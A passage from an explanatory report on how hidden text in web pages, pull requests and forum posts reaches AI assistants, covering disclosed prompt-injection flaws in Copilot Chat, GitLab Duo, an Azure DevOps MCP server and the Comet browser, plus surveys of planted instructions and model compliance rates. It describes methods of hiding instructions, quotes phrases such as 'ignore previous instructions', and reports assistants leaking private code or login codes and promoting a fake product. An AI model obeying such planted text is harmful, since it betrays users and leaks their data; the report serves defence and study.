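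A chunk also usually has no record that part of it was hidden. The extractor takes each string from a specific element but outputs only the strings. Pipelines often store a few details with the text, such as the title, date and address that Trafilatura can supply, but these describe the whole page. Guo and Wei's test collection labels each page with the channel and whether the planted text is visible, which was possible because the researchers had planted the text themselves. A working pipeline would have to create these labels during extraction, while the page's structure is still available.

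## Which platforms remove hidden text and which pass it on

A pipeline can only drop or label hidden text that it receives, and many platforms send different text through different interfaces. For example, a crawler may get a cleaned version of a page, while the same site's API returns everything the author typed.

Platforms now also have their own AI assistants, or official tools that connect them to other companies' assistants. Researchers found that assistants on GitHub, GitLab and Azure DevOps received text that reviewers on those sites couldn't see.

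### GitHub's pages and GitHub's API

On GitHub, people reading an issue or a pull request see the cleaned HTML, without comments, unused link definitions or any markup that isn't on the site's approved list. The API returns the markdown source unless a program requests the converted HTML or plain text. Nakibly and Babo found that most AI agents on GitHub receive the raw text, and this default helps explain why.

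Whether a reviewer sees hidden text also depends on where it is in a pull request. GitHub shows the changed files as a comparison of source lines, so a new HTML comment in a markdown file is visible unless the reviewer switches to the rendered comparison. The pull request's description appears only in rendered form. To find a comment there, a reviewer generally has to open the description for editing, which requires write access to the project.

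Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that when a researcher posted a hidden comment in a pull request, the project's owner got the usual notification, but it didn't reveal the comment.

### GitHub's warnings about invisible characters

GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a warning on files that contain direction controls, the invisible characters used in the Trojan Source attack. People who had used the controls on purpose could ignore the warning.

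On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced a warning for hidden Unicode text in general, which it said can make code appear one way and be interpreted another, "especially by AI". GitHub advises reviewers to open the file in an editor that displays the characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and check that they are needed. Two weeks later, GitHub (2025) extended the warning to the page that shows a single commit, or saved change.

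GitHub's 2021 warning leaves the hidden characters in the file. It appears only on the website, so a program that downloads the file gets the characters without the warning. It also covers only files, while strangers on GitHub mostly write in issues and comments. Maintainers of a project with Hebrew or Arabic translations may see the warning so often that they stop reading it.

### What GitHub keeps from AI agents

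GitHub removes some hidden text before it reaches the Copilot cloud agent, an AI system that takes on programming tasks and proposes changes to a project. According to its documentation, GitHub "filters hidden characters" from what users write. The documentation's example is an HTML comment in an issue or a pull request comment, so "characters" evidently means more than invisible Unicode. The documentation doesn't specify what else the filter removes, including whether it removes unused link definitions or alt text. Researchers reported gaps in this filtering in August 2025 and April 2026.

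The documentation describes filtering for issues and comments but doesn't mention the project's own files, which the agent also reads, so comments in those files may still reach it. An outsider can add one only by getting a change accepted, and reviewers would normally see the comment in the diff.

GitHub also limits who can influence the agent. Only people with write access can start it, and it never receives comments from anyone else. If a project runs the agent automatically, GitHub by default ignores events caused by people without write access. A stranger's best remaining option is to file an issue that looks like an ordinary bug report, which a maintainer then assigns to the agent. The comment filter is most useful here, because the maintainer approved the issue after reading the rendered version.

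If hidden instructions get through, other safeguards limit the damage. The agent has restricted internet access, can push changes to only one branch of the project, and needs a person to review and merge its work.

Agents made by other companies often reach GitHub through its MCP server, which gives them tools for tasks such as fetching an issue. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting AI assistants to other software. GitHub (2025) announced that its server filters invisible Unicode characters, hidden HTML attributes and invisible markdown from issues, pull requests and comments. An agent that reads the same posts through the ordinary API would not get this protection.

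The server also has an optional "lockdown mode" for public projects. According to GitHub, it shows agents only items from users with push access (permission to change the code). This stops strangers' hidden text even if they use a new method to hide it. But it also removes their visible text, so it doesn't suit an agent that sorts bug reports from the public.

### The hidden comment in Copilot Chat

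Copilot Chat, which answers questions about code on GitHub's website, is a separate product from the cloud agent. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found that Copilot Chat read hidden comments in pull request descriptions.

Mayraz first tried a visible prompt with a harmless test word, then found that the same prompt worked inside an HTML comment. When Mayraz logged in as a different user and opened the pull request, Copilot received the hidden text there too. Anyone who asked Copilot about that page could therefore get an answer influenced by text the page didn't display.

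Copilot Chat runs with the user's permissions, including access to private code. Mayraz showed that a hidden comment could make it recommend a malicious software package or leak private code through images in its answer. Legit Security rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* likewise reports that hidden comments gave full control over the assistant's responses.

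GitHub had fixed the flaw by 14 August 2025, when it turned off images in Copilot Chat's answers. The details became public on 8 October, according to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

The fix stopped data from leaving by that route. Legit Security's account doesn't mention any change to what Copilot Chat receives, so the assistant may still have read hidden comments afterwards. If it did, a comment could still have affected its advice, because recommending a bad package doesn't require an image. GitHub may have added a filter since. The cloud agent's documentation describes a different product, so it doesn't show whether Copilot Chat now filters hidden comments.

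### White formulas and GitLab Duo

Legit Security had found a similar flaw in GitLab Duo, the assistant built into the code host GitLab, and reported it to the company on 12 February 2025. Legit Security published *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* on 22 May.

The researchers hid instructions in issues, commit messages, source code and merge requests (GitLab's term for pull requests). Duo responded to the hidden text in all four places because it used the whole context of the page.

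They concealed text with invisible Unicode characters and with GitLab's mathematical formulas, which allowed white text on a white page, much like the coloured formulas that Nakibly and Babo looked for on GitHub. They also encoded some instructions as strings of letters and digits. A reviewer could see an encoded string but would be unlikely to understand it, so it wouldn't count as a visibility gap. A filter that compared displayed text with extracted text would therefore miss the encoded string, though it would find the white formula.

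As in the Copilot case, Duo had the user's permissions, and the researchers extracted private source code through its answers. Duo displayed its answers line by line as the model produced them, and HTML in an unfinished answer could become active. An image in the answer could then send data to another website.

GitLab's published patch stops Duo from displaying images, forms and similar elements that point to sites outside gitlab.com. GitLab also told the researchers that it had dealt with the prompt injection itself, but their account describes only this patch. It is unclear whether GitLab removes hidden text before Duo reads it, trains or instructs the model to ignore it, or does something else.

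This matters because some of the effects the researchers demonstrated don't need an image. For example, they could get Duo to present a malicious merge request as safe. A reviewer who relied on Duo's summary would then be misled by text on the page they were reviewing.

### Azure DevOps and the missing markers

In July 2026, the security firm Manifold Security disclosed a flaw in the official MCP server for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. HTML comments in a pull request description did not appear on the web page, but the API returned them in full and the MCP server passed them to the reviewer's AI agent (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review*, 2026).

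Microsoft's server already used spotlighting, a technique that puts markers around untrusted text so that a model can tell that text apart from its instructions. The tools that fetch wiki pages and build logs added the markers through a shared function. The tool that fetches a pull request never called that function, so it returned the description without markers.

Manifold tested the consequences on a local copy of the server. A contributor to one project opened an ordinary-looking pull request, and a reviewer asked an AI agent to check it. The agent read a confidential wiki page in another project and posted its contents where the contributor could see them. Manifold got the same result with both Microsoft's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

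For an attack using a hidden comment to work, the reviewer must have access to things that the contributor doesn't, which Manifold considers normal because reviewers are often more senior. The agent must also be allowed to use its tools without asking, as it was in Manifold's test. A reviewer who had to approve each step might well have noticed a request involving an unrelated project, but nobody would be there to notice it if the team ran reviews automatically.

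Adding the missing markers would only identify which text the model should distrust, and the model might still follow that text. The comment would still reach the agent without the reviewer seeing it.

Microsoft acknowledged the report, according to eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*. A spokesperson told The Hacker News the issue was "a known class of AI risk" and advised customers to review changes before asking an AI tool to act on them. That advice is little use here because the page a reviewer would check doesn't display the comment.

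There is no documented fix. On 21 July, The Hacker News checked the server's current source code and found the pull request tool still unprotected. The newest release then, from 24 June, predated the disclosure. Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026), published on 5 August, covers the version of the server that Microsoft hosts and mentions neither the flaw nor a fix. It reports that Microsoft had recently reorganised the local server's tools to match the hosted ones, so the tool Manifold examined may have changed. Manifold did not test the hosted server, but told The Hacker News that the fault was in the server's code, not in how agents connect to it.

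More AI systems are now reading pull requests on Azure DevOps. Hellem (2026) announced in *Copilot Code Reviews for Azure Repos is generally available* that Copilot's code review became generally available there on 20 November 2026. Teams would be wise to check whether Copilot receives hidden comments before turning it on.

Administrators can already search open pull request descriptions for comments and check their agents' logs for actions taken in other projects during a review. As of July, nobody had publicly reported a real attack of this kind.

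The three code-host cases all involve what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted text and can send data out. GitHub's fix and the GitLab patch that Legit Security describes each blocked a route for sending data out. This is a quick and sensible repair, but it has to be repeated for each new route. In Manifold's test, the route was the pull request's own comment thread, which a review tool may have a good reason to write in.

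### A Reddit spoiler and the Comet browser

In July 2025, Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the browser company Brave, tested a competitor, Comet, on a Reddit post containing hidden text. Comet is made by the AI company Perplexity and has an assistant that can summarise pages and operate websites for the user. The assistant read the hidden text.

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a Reddit comment with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. When a user asked Perplexity's Comet assistant to summarize the page, it received the hidden text with the rest of the page and followed the instructions. It collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from other websites, then posted both in a reply on Reddit. An attacker could have used them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

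Reddit's spoiler tag worked as intended, and a moderator could have read the whole comment with one click. The fault was in Comet, which didn't separate the user's request from the text of the page. The same instructions in plain view would presumably have worked as well. The spoiler tag made it less likely that other readers would see the comment and report it before someone asked for a summary.

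Perplexity made a first fix on 27 July, two days after Brave reported the problem, but Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. The flaw appeared to be closed on 13 August, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Brave later updated the post to say that further tests showed Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. Brave has a commercial interest in finding fault with a rival, though the dated timeline makes its account easier to check than most.

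In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported another flaw in Comet, this one involving instructions that people couldn't make out in images. Withholding covered text from the assistant would not have blocked these instructions.

Reddit could stop sending spoiler text until a reader clicks, which would keep the text from simple crawlers and from assistants that read only the loaded page. But this would slow the site down for readers, and the API would still return the text in each comment as both markdown and converted HTML. Other companies' assistants will go on receiving Reddit text in forms that Reddit doesn't control, so they have to treat all of it as untrusted.

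Reddit blocks one common channel for hidden text because its markdown doesn't accept raw HTML, so members can't add their own HTML elements to a comment. This rule doesn't affect link definitions and spoilers, which are part of markdown or of Reddit's additions to it.

### Question sites, forums and blogs

Stack Exchange, the company behind Stack Overflow, stores posts as markdown and allows a short list of HTML tags. Its API returns HTML by default and markdown on request. The public data dump contains both the HTML of current posts and the source of earlier revisions, so two files in the same download can contain different hidden text. Authors have long used HTML comments in the source to name the programming language of a code sample, and most comments a filter finds there will be these harmless labels.

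When someone suggests an edit to a Stack Exchange post, the reviewer can compare either the rendered versions or the markdown. The markdown comparison would show a new HTML comment or an unused link definition, but a reviewer who looks only at the rendered versions would approve the edit without seeing either.

Discourse, widely used forum software, stores both the text a member typed, called the "raw" post, and the HTML converted from it, called the "cooked" post. Its API can supply both. Readers see the cooked post, and the edit history lets people compare changes in either version. A company indexing a Discourse forum can avoid some hidden text by using the cooked version, but both versions include alt text and the text of spoilers and collapsed sections.

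WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's blogs, filters HTML mainly according to the user's role. Visitors who comment can use only a few HTML tags. On a standard single-site installation, editors and administrators can publish any HTML, including styles that hide text. A blog with many editors and administrators may therefore have more hidden text in its articles than in its comments.

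WordPress can't simply delete every HTML comment from its database, because its own editor uses comments to mark where each paragraph, image or gallery begins and ends. WordPress removes these markers when it builds the page, but comments that an author typed can stay in the served HTML. Its API gives the public the finished HTML and gives the source only to users who have permission to edit the post. Exports of a whole site contain the source with all its comments.

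Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets, describes each model in a markdown file called a model card. Visitors see the rendered card, while programs that download the model's files get the source. The source starts with a block of settings, some of which the site displays as tags and links beside the text. An agent that reads the file to learn how to use a model receives that block and any HTML comments below it.

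### Testing a platform with a marker

Few operators fully document what each of their interfaces returns, and software updates can make that documentation wrong. An operator can test its interfaces in an afternoon by posting a marker page like the one for testing extractors, with a different invented word in each channel, and checking which words each interface returns. The words contain no instructions, so the test is harmless even if an outside crawler collects the page.

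On a forum that accepts markdown and some HTML, the page could look like this:

```
This sentence contains tolvimer.

<!-- grastune -->

[unused]: /test "pendovik"

![sarquelt](/test.png)

<details><summary>humbrane</summary>yostilde</details>
```

The image should exist, because the browser will display the alt text if it doesn't. The tester should use an ordinary new member's account, since the software may let administrators post markup that it removes for everyone else. The visible word is a control, so if an interface doesn't return it, the tester is probably looking at an old copy of the page or at the wrong post.

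The tester then looks for each word everywhere the post appears. People see the post on the rendered page and in the moderation queue, revision comparisons and notification emails. Software reads it from the served HTML, each API format, the news feed and the data export. Mobile apps need a separate check because they may display the post differently.

Suppose the forum in the town with the café on Mill Lane gets these results:

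| Where the word is | Moderation queue | Served HTML | API | Site search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HTML comment | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unused link definition | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alt text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label of collapsed section | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text of collapsed section | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The visibility gap for each interface is the set of words in its column that are missing from the moderators' column. The gap is two words for the served HTML and four for the API. The forum could offer converted HTML through its API, which would remove two of the four. It could also show moderators the alt text and expand collapsed sections for them, which would remove the rest.

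The last column is the most worrying because a search for "grastune" finds the post, which means the forum built its search index from the stored source. A chatbot that used the same index would receive text from comments that no moderator had seen. Any member could run this check. The invented words should not resemble each other, because a search engine that tolerates misspellings might otherwise match a hidden word to the visible one.

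Testing an AI assistant takes more care. If someone asks it to list the unusual words on the page and it includes "grastune", the comment has reached it. If it leaves the word out, it may still have received the word and ignored it. The operator can find out by checking the logs for the exact text that went into the prompt. Mayraz's first experiment on Copilot Chat was similar, but its hidden text was a prompt, so a success showed that the assistant had both received the text and obeyed it. A plain marker tests only whether the assistant receives the text, which a platform can prevent by changing what it sends.

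For invisible characters, the tester can put one from each family inside a visible word and count the characters that every interface returns.

Editing the post and repeating the test is also worthwhile, as is posting it again through the API or by email if the forum allows that. Some software cleans text when a member submits it, and some when it displays the page. If cleaning happens only at submission, a new filter won't affect old posts, and text that arrives by another route may bypass the filter. Azure DevOps had a similar fault when returning text, because one tool skipped a step that others performed.

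After deleting the page, the tester can search for the words again. Any that still appear are in a cache, an export or an index that the operator will have to clean separately.

### The platforms side by side

The table shows what each platform usually does with hidden text. The last column gives the date of the latest evidence, or "standing design" for long-established features with no dated test. Any of these results can vary with a platform's settings and version.

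| Platform | What reviewers see | Served HTML | API or export | Known filtering | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Rendered posts; source comparison for files | Cleaned of styling and, normally, comments | Markdown source by default | Comments withheld from the cloud agent; MCP server filters hidden text; warnings on files | December 2025 for the MCP server; agent documentation undated |
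| GitLab | Rendered posts; source comparison for files | White formula text present in 2025 | Markdown source | Duo no longer displays images or forms from outside sites; handling of hidden text not documented in the disclosure | May 2025 |
| Azure DevOps | Rendered descriptions, without comments | Comments not displayed; presence in the HTML needs a test | Comments returned in full | Markers in some MCP tools but not the pull request tool; no documented fix | July and August 2026 |
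| Reddit | Spoilers covered until clicked | Spoiler text included | Markdown and HTML | No raw HTML from members | August 2025 for spoilers |
| Stack Exchange | Rendered posts; markdown comparison available for edits | Short list of allowed tags | HTML, with markdown on request; both in the dump | Tag list | Standing design |
| Discourse | Rendered posts; source comparison available | "Cooked" HTML, with collapsed text | Both "raw" and "cooked" | List of allowed HTML | Standing design |
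| WordPress | Rendered posts and comments | Authors' HTML comments can remain | Finished HTML for the public; source in exports | Few tags for visitors; almost none removed for editors | Standing design |
| Hugging Face | Rendered model card | Converted card | Source file, with settings and comments | Downloads are unchanged | Standing design |
| Wikipedia | Source comparison for recent edits | Comments absent from the old parser's HTML, present in Parsoid's | Wikitext with comments in dumps | Edit filters written by trusted editors | June 2026 for the parser change |

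## How common hidden instructions are and how often models follow them

Whether these gaps cause harm depends on how many people use them to instruct AI systems and how often the systems follow those instructions. A search of 1.2 billion web pages found instructions to AI systems, hidden or visible, on about one page in 124,000, and most came from the people who run the websites. In tests, newer models seldom follow them, but the rate varies a lot with the model, the instruction and the form in which the model receives the page.

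### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, the web archive that Graf and colleagues also used. That half came to 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts (site names such as en.wikipedia.org). Having a language model read that many pages would have cost too much, so Khodayari's team searched for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and variations on it.

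Most of the matches were false alarms, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and kept those that worked as instructions to a machine. They kept 12,075 of the 27,860 matches from Common Crawl, which appeared on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 instructions. The added instructions are useful as examples, but they can't be used to estimate how common such instructions are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched a search phrase.

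After ignoring small differences in wording, Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the 15,387 instructions, which means that far fewer than 15,387 people wrote them. The most common template, which tells the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Another had 1,262 copies on a single host.

More than half of the instructions tried to spoil the model's output, for example by asking it to print the word "cabbage" five million times. About 4,100 tried to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,100 tried to expose bots by asking any AI to include a telltale phrase in its reply. Some 1,500 promoted a product, page or person. Only 13 tried to steal data. (Some instructions belong to more than one of these groups.)

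### Where the instructions were

| Place | Instructions | Share | Can a forum member put text there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% | No |
| HTML elements | 4,608 | 30% | Yes |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% | Only if the platform copies posts into it |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4% | Only if the platform keeps HTML comments |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% | Sometimes, through a post's title or summary |

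HTTP headers are lines that a server sends ahead of the page. Structured data is a machine-readable summary of the page, mostly for search engines. Of the comments, 356 are in HTML, 318 are in JavaScript and one is in XML.

Khodayari and colleagues counted the 10,779 instructions outside the HTML elements, 70% of the collection, as hidden because browsers don't display them. For the rest, they opened the pages in a browser in January 2026 and found 2,703 instructions that a visitor couldn't see and 236 that a visitor could. Another 1,583 had disappeared, and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load. In total, a little over 87% of the collection was hidden.

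The 2,703 instructions hidden by styling used these methods, often several at once:

| Method | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Text colour close to the background colour | 2,397 |
| Another element covering the text | 1,860 |
| Position outside the visible part of the window | 1,802 |
| Tiny letters | 1,358 |
| Element no more than one pixel wide or high | 851 |
| display:none or visibility:hidden | 281 |
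| Clipping | 108 |
| Placement behind other layers | 29 |
| Full transparency | 20 |
| Large offset that moves text off the screen | 20 |

Several of the extractors described earlier look for display:none, which at most a tenth of these instructions used. None compares the text colour with the background colour, a check that would have caught almost nine in ten.

The 87% figure is probably too high. The researchers treated text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5, on a scale from 1 for identical colours to 21 for black on white. Accessibility guidelines use 4.5 as the minimum for comfortable reading, but people can read plenty of text below that, such as mid-grey (#777777) on white, which scores 4.48. Visitors may also have been able to scroll to some of the text outside the window. Structured data often repeats what is on the page, such as a job description, so some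 of the instructions in it may have had a visible copy.

Unit 42's study, by contrast, found visible text more often than any method of hiding text. Part of the difference may come from how Khodayari and colleagues count. If a site sends the same header with a thousand pages, it adds a thousand hidden instructions to their total.

### Who wrote them

For the Common Crawl pages, Khodayari and colleagues also worked out who had added each instruction:

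| Source | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Third parties, such as employers on a job site | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and posts | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

The last two rows cover user-editable platforms and together hold 19% of the instructions. Their share rises to 35% without the 5,408 instructions that operators put in headers, which site members can't set.

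User comments seem to account for few of the hidden instructions but a fairly large share of the sites that contain them. Instructions came from comments on 81 of the 285 hosts (28%), with fewer than three instructions each. A moderator is therefore more likely to face one odd comment than many. If 3.4% of the pages accepted comments, as in Graf and colleagues' sample, about 41 million pages would accept them, and three in a million of those would contain an instruction from a user.

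The figures for hidden text combine all three sources, so the number of hidden instructions among the 220 is unknown. Many were probably visible, because telling a suspected bot to ignore its instructions and write a poem is a common joke on forums, and the joke works only if other people can read it.

The most visited sites generally had low rates, but rates were raised on job listing and shopping sites, even popular ones. One instruction in the collection was for AI assistants that write job applications to begin them with "I AM A BOT". An employer who adds such a line wants to know which applicants used AI. The line is still an indirect prompt injection, and a job-search assistant that indexes the listing will receive it.

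### What a search for phrases misses

Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and sites that block its crawler, which excludes most social media. It also stores served HTML, so it can't contain text that a platform removes before sending the page, such as hidden comments on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo found about 92 candidates per million posts there, compared with 10 instructions per million pages in Common Crawl. Many of the GitHub candidates came from projects' own templates, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing, but they show how much a search of served pages can miss.

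A phrase search also finds only phrases written in ordinary letters. It will miss messages in tag characters, words split by a zero width space, and the strings of letters and digits that Legit Security used against GitLab Duo. It will miss most instructions in other languages and any English instruction with unfamiliar wording. Site operators can also show an instruction only to visitors that look like AI agents, and Common Crawl would then save the ordinary page. A forum member normally cannot do this.

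Hidden false claims are the largest gap in the evidence because they contain no command to search for. Finding them would require comparing an extractor's output with the text on the screen and checking the differences. Nobody appears to have done that for a large sample of web pages.

All of these omissions lower the count. Khodayari and colleagues accordingly describe their result as a lower bound for explicit instructions in text.

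### How long they stay online

To find out how old the instructions were, the researchers looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months before, 93.1% already contained an instruction. The share was 77.3% at six months and 65.8% at twelve.

These percentages give the ages of instructions still present in October 2025, and they would be similar on a site whose moderators removed most new ones. Suppose a forum receives ten hidden instructions a month, and moderators delete nine within a day and never notice the tenth. A search two years later would find about 24 instructions, half of them more than a year old, and miss the 216 that moderators had deleted.

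The instructions look less durable when tracked forward from October. By the browser check in January 2026, 34% of those in HTML elements had gone, some because a job listing had expired or the site had changed a form. Some sites may also have shown the automated browser a different page, although the researchers rechecked by hand. Headers probably explain much of the long survival, since an operator has little reason to look at a header again after setting it.

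### Google's 32% rise

Google ran a similar search on several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the page around it, and then had people check the results. The pages included blogs, forums and comment sections, but not social media, which Google is keeping for a separate study.

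Most of the hidden instructions Google found were harmless or self-interested. Some site owners asked AI assistants to change their tone, others asked them to add useful context to summaries, and businesses tried to get themselves recommended. One page was designed to lure AI readers to another page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete a user's files, but Google thought these looked like experiments and pranks by individuals.

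The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the rise is hard to interpret. An increase from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance. An increase from 2,500 to 3,300 would be far too large to be chance, but one operator adding the same text to hundreds of pages could still account for it.

The security company Forcepoint published its own findings the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, these included instructions for a complete PayPal payment, written for AI agents that can spend money. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint thought templates shared between websites pointed to organised tools.

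### Thirteen models and four versions of each page

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models follow the instructions they had collected. They randomly chose 100 different instructions, paired each with a page where it had appeared, and asked 13 models to summarise the page. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers read all the answers.

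| Format | Model followed the instruction | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, from Beautiful Soup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot, a structured outline of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The errors occurred because HTML and raw responses were often too long for the model. The model can't follow hidden instructions when a run fails, so a low rate in these rows doesn't by itself show that it resists them.

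Khodayari and colleagues think plain text does worst because flattening a page removes the HTML markup that can show a model when a sentence is inside an invisible block or a comment. The sentence then looks like any other part of the article.

The errors alone can't account for the difference. Excluding the failed HTML runs raises the HTML rate only to 1.4%. For HTML to match plain text, models would have had to follow the hidden instruction in about 14% of the failed runs, and even the small models followed it in only 8% of plain-text runs. Length is a better alternative explanation, since models may pay less attention to one sentence in a hundred pages of code than in two pages of prose. But snapshots are much shorter than HTML and had the same rate as HTML, which fits the researchers' explanation.

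However, the four formats didn't all contain the same instructions. Beautiful Soup normally drops comments and never receives headers, so some of the 100 instructions were probably missing from the plain text. If half were missing, the models followed 7.8% of those they received. Snapshots can also omit hidden text, so their low rate may be partly due to instructions the models never received.

The models' warnings also count somewhat against the explanation. The medium-sized and commercial models pointed out injections fairly often in all four formats, whereas they should have been much worse at recognising attacks in plain text if clues in the markup mattered most. The wording alone was probably enough to reveal the attacks, since "ignore all previous instructions" looks suspicious with or without HTML tags. Researchers could settle the question by giving models the same plain text twice,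 once with a note marking which sentences had been hidden.

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 4.2% of the instructions across all formats. The rate was 1.2% for large open models, 0.6% for medium-sized open models, and also 0.6% for the two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. In six runs, a model recognised the injection but still followed it. In one case, it warned about the page but switched to German as instructed.

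These rates apply to the instructions people actually post, many of which are absurd. A model asked for a summary is unlikely to obey an instruction to print "cabbage" five million times, but an attacker might succeed more often with an instruction closer to the user's request.

### A pirate summary

A test from September 2025 suggests that models would follow some hidden instructions. Verma and Yadav hid their own instructions in 140 made-up web pages and asked two open models for a one-paragraph summary of each. Llama 4 Scout followed the instructions in 41 pages (29.3%) and Gemma 9B in 22 (15.7%). In the published example, the hidden text asked for a summary in the style of a pirate, which a model can provide while still doing what the user wants.

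| Where the instruction was | Followed by Llama 4 Scout | Followed by Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta tag | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Transparent block | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden script element | 2 | 0 |
| Block with display:none, aria-label, alt text or encoded attribute | 0 | 0 |

The models received each page's HTML as well as its visible text. Llama followed the injected instructions in 41 cases, and in 31 of them the instructions appeared only in the HTML, where the markup contained clues that they were hidden. Keeping the HTML is therefore not a dependable defence, at least for models like these.

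The gap between 29.3% and the 1.1% that Khodayari and colleagues measured on HTML probably has several causes. The pirate instruction is easier to obey than most real ones, the short artificial pages contain less other text, and the models were older. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so their individual contributions are unknown.

### Twelve assistants and a fake review

Tests of a bare model leave out the extractors and safeguards that finished products add. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a test of consumer chat services on 10 and 11 June 2026. The testers invented a brand of wireless earbuds and wrote a fake community review of it. They hid instructions far off the screen for AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and add a code to the answer. Each assistant got its own copy of the page with its own code,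 so the server's log showed which assistants had fetched their copy.

| Result | Assistants |
|---|---|
| Fetched the page and obeyed | Mistral |
| Fetched the page and warned the user about the instruction | Claude, Grok, Kimi |
| Fetched the page and didn't follow the instruction | Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE |
| Fetched the page but told the user it couldn't | Perplexity |
| Never fetched the page | ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI |

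Mistral first summarised the complaints in the review, then added that the earbuds were the best on the market, followed by the code.

One of the nine assistants followed the instruction (11%), but with so few assistants the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 48%. All except Perplexity were run only once, so another run could have changed any of their results. The log shows only that the assistant's software downloaded the page. Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and ERNIE may have ignored the instruction, or their extractors may have removed it before the text reached the model. Of the four assistants that clearly received the instruction, one followed it.

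The page also contained a visible false claim that the battery stops holding a charge after about three months. Of the eight assistants that answered from the page, Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE repeated this as fact, though three of them had not followed the hidden instruction. The other four repeated the claim but warned that the evidence was weak. Li's hidden security certificate had a similar effect. This suggests that planted claims on a forum deserve at least as much attention as planted commands.

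### What companies report about newer models

AI companies publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5's largest agent-safety gains over its predecessor were in resisting prompt injection.

The card includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) puts an attacker's chance of success against Opus 5 at 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The 15-attempt figure was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

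If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The lower result suggests that successes cluster in a few weak spots, though rounding could explain some of the difference. Someone who can post freely on a forum can make far more than 15 attempts, so the single-attempt figure better describes the risk from a prankster's one comment than the risk from a determined attacker.

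Browser tests are more relevant to hidden web text. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time when it operated a browser without extra safeguards. With the safeguards, none succeeded in 129 scenarios, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* also reports. The safeguards check what the model reads for injections and review risky actions before they happen. Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate for scenarios of the same kind could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. For a company that runs Opus 5 in its own retrieval pipeline without these checks, the 3.7% figure is the more relevant one, though neither may apply.

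In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks typed directly into the chat seldom worked, but those that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Hidden text on a wiki or forum reaches a model in the second way. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, notes that those two Anthropic models resist indirect prompt injection better than before. Both companies released newer models in November, including the pair in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the Opus 5 percentages are already a few months out of date.

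In one of its system cards, Anthropic groups the injection tests by what the agent is doing, such as coding, computer use or browser use, with no separate category for comments, alt text or invisible characters. The browser tests may well include hidden text, since it is a standard way to attack a browsing agent, but the headline figures don't separate it from visible text. A forum operator can learn from such a card that a model resists attacks on web pages in general, but not whether it would treat an HTML comment differently from the same words in visible text.

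## Removing, exposing or labelling hidden text before indexing

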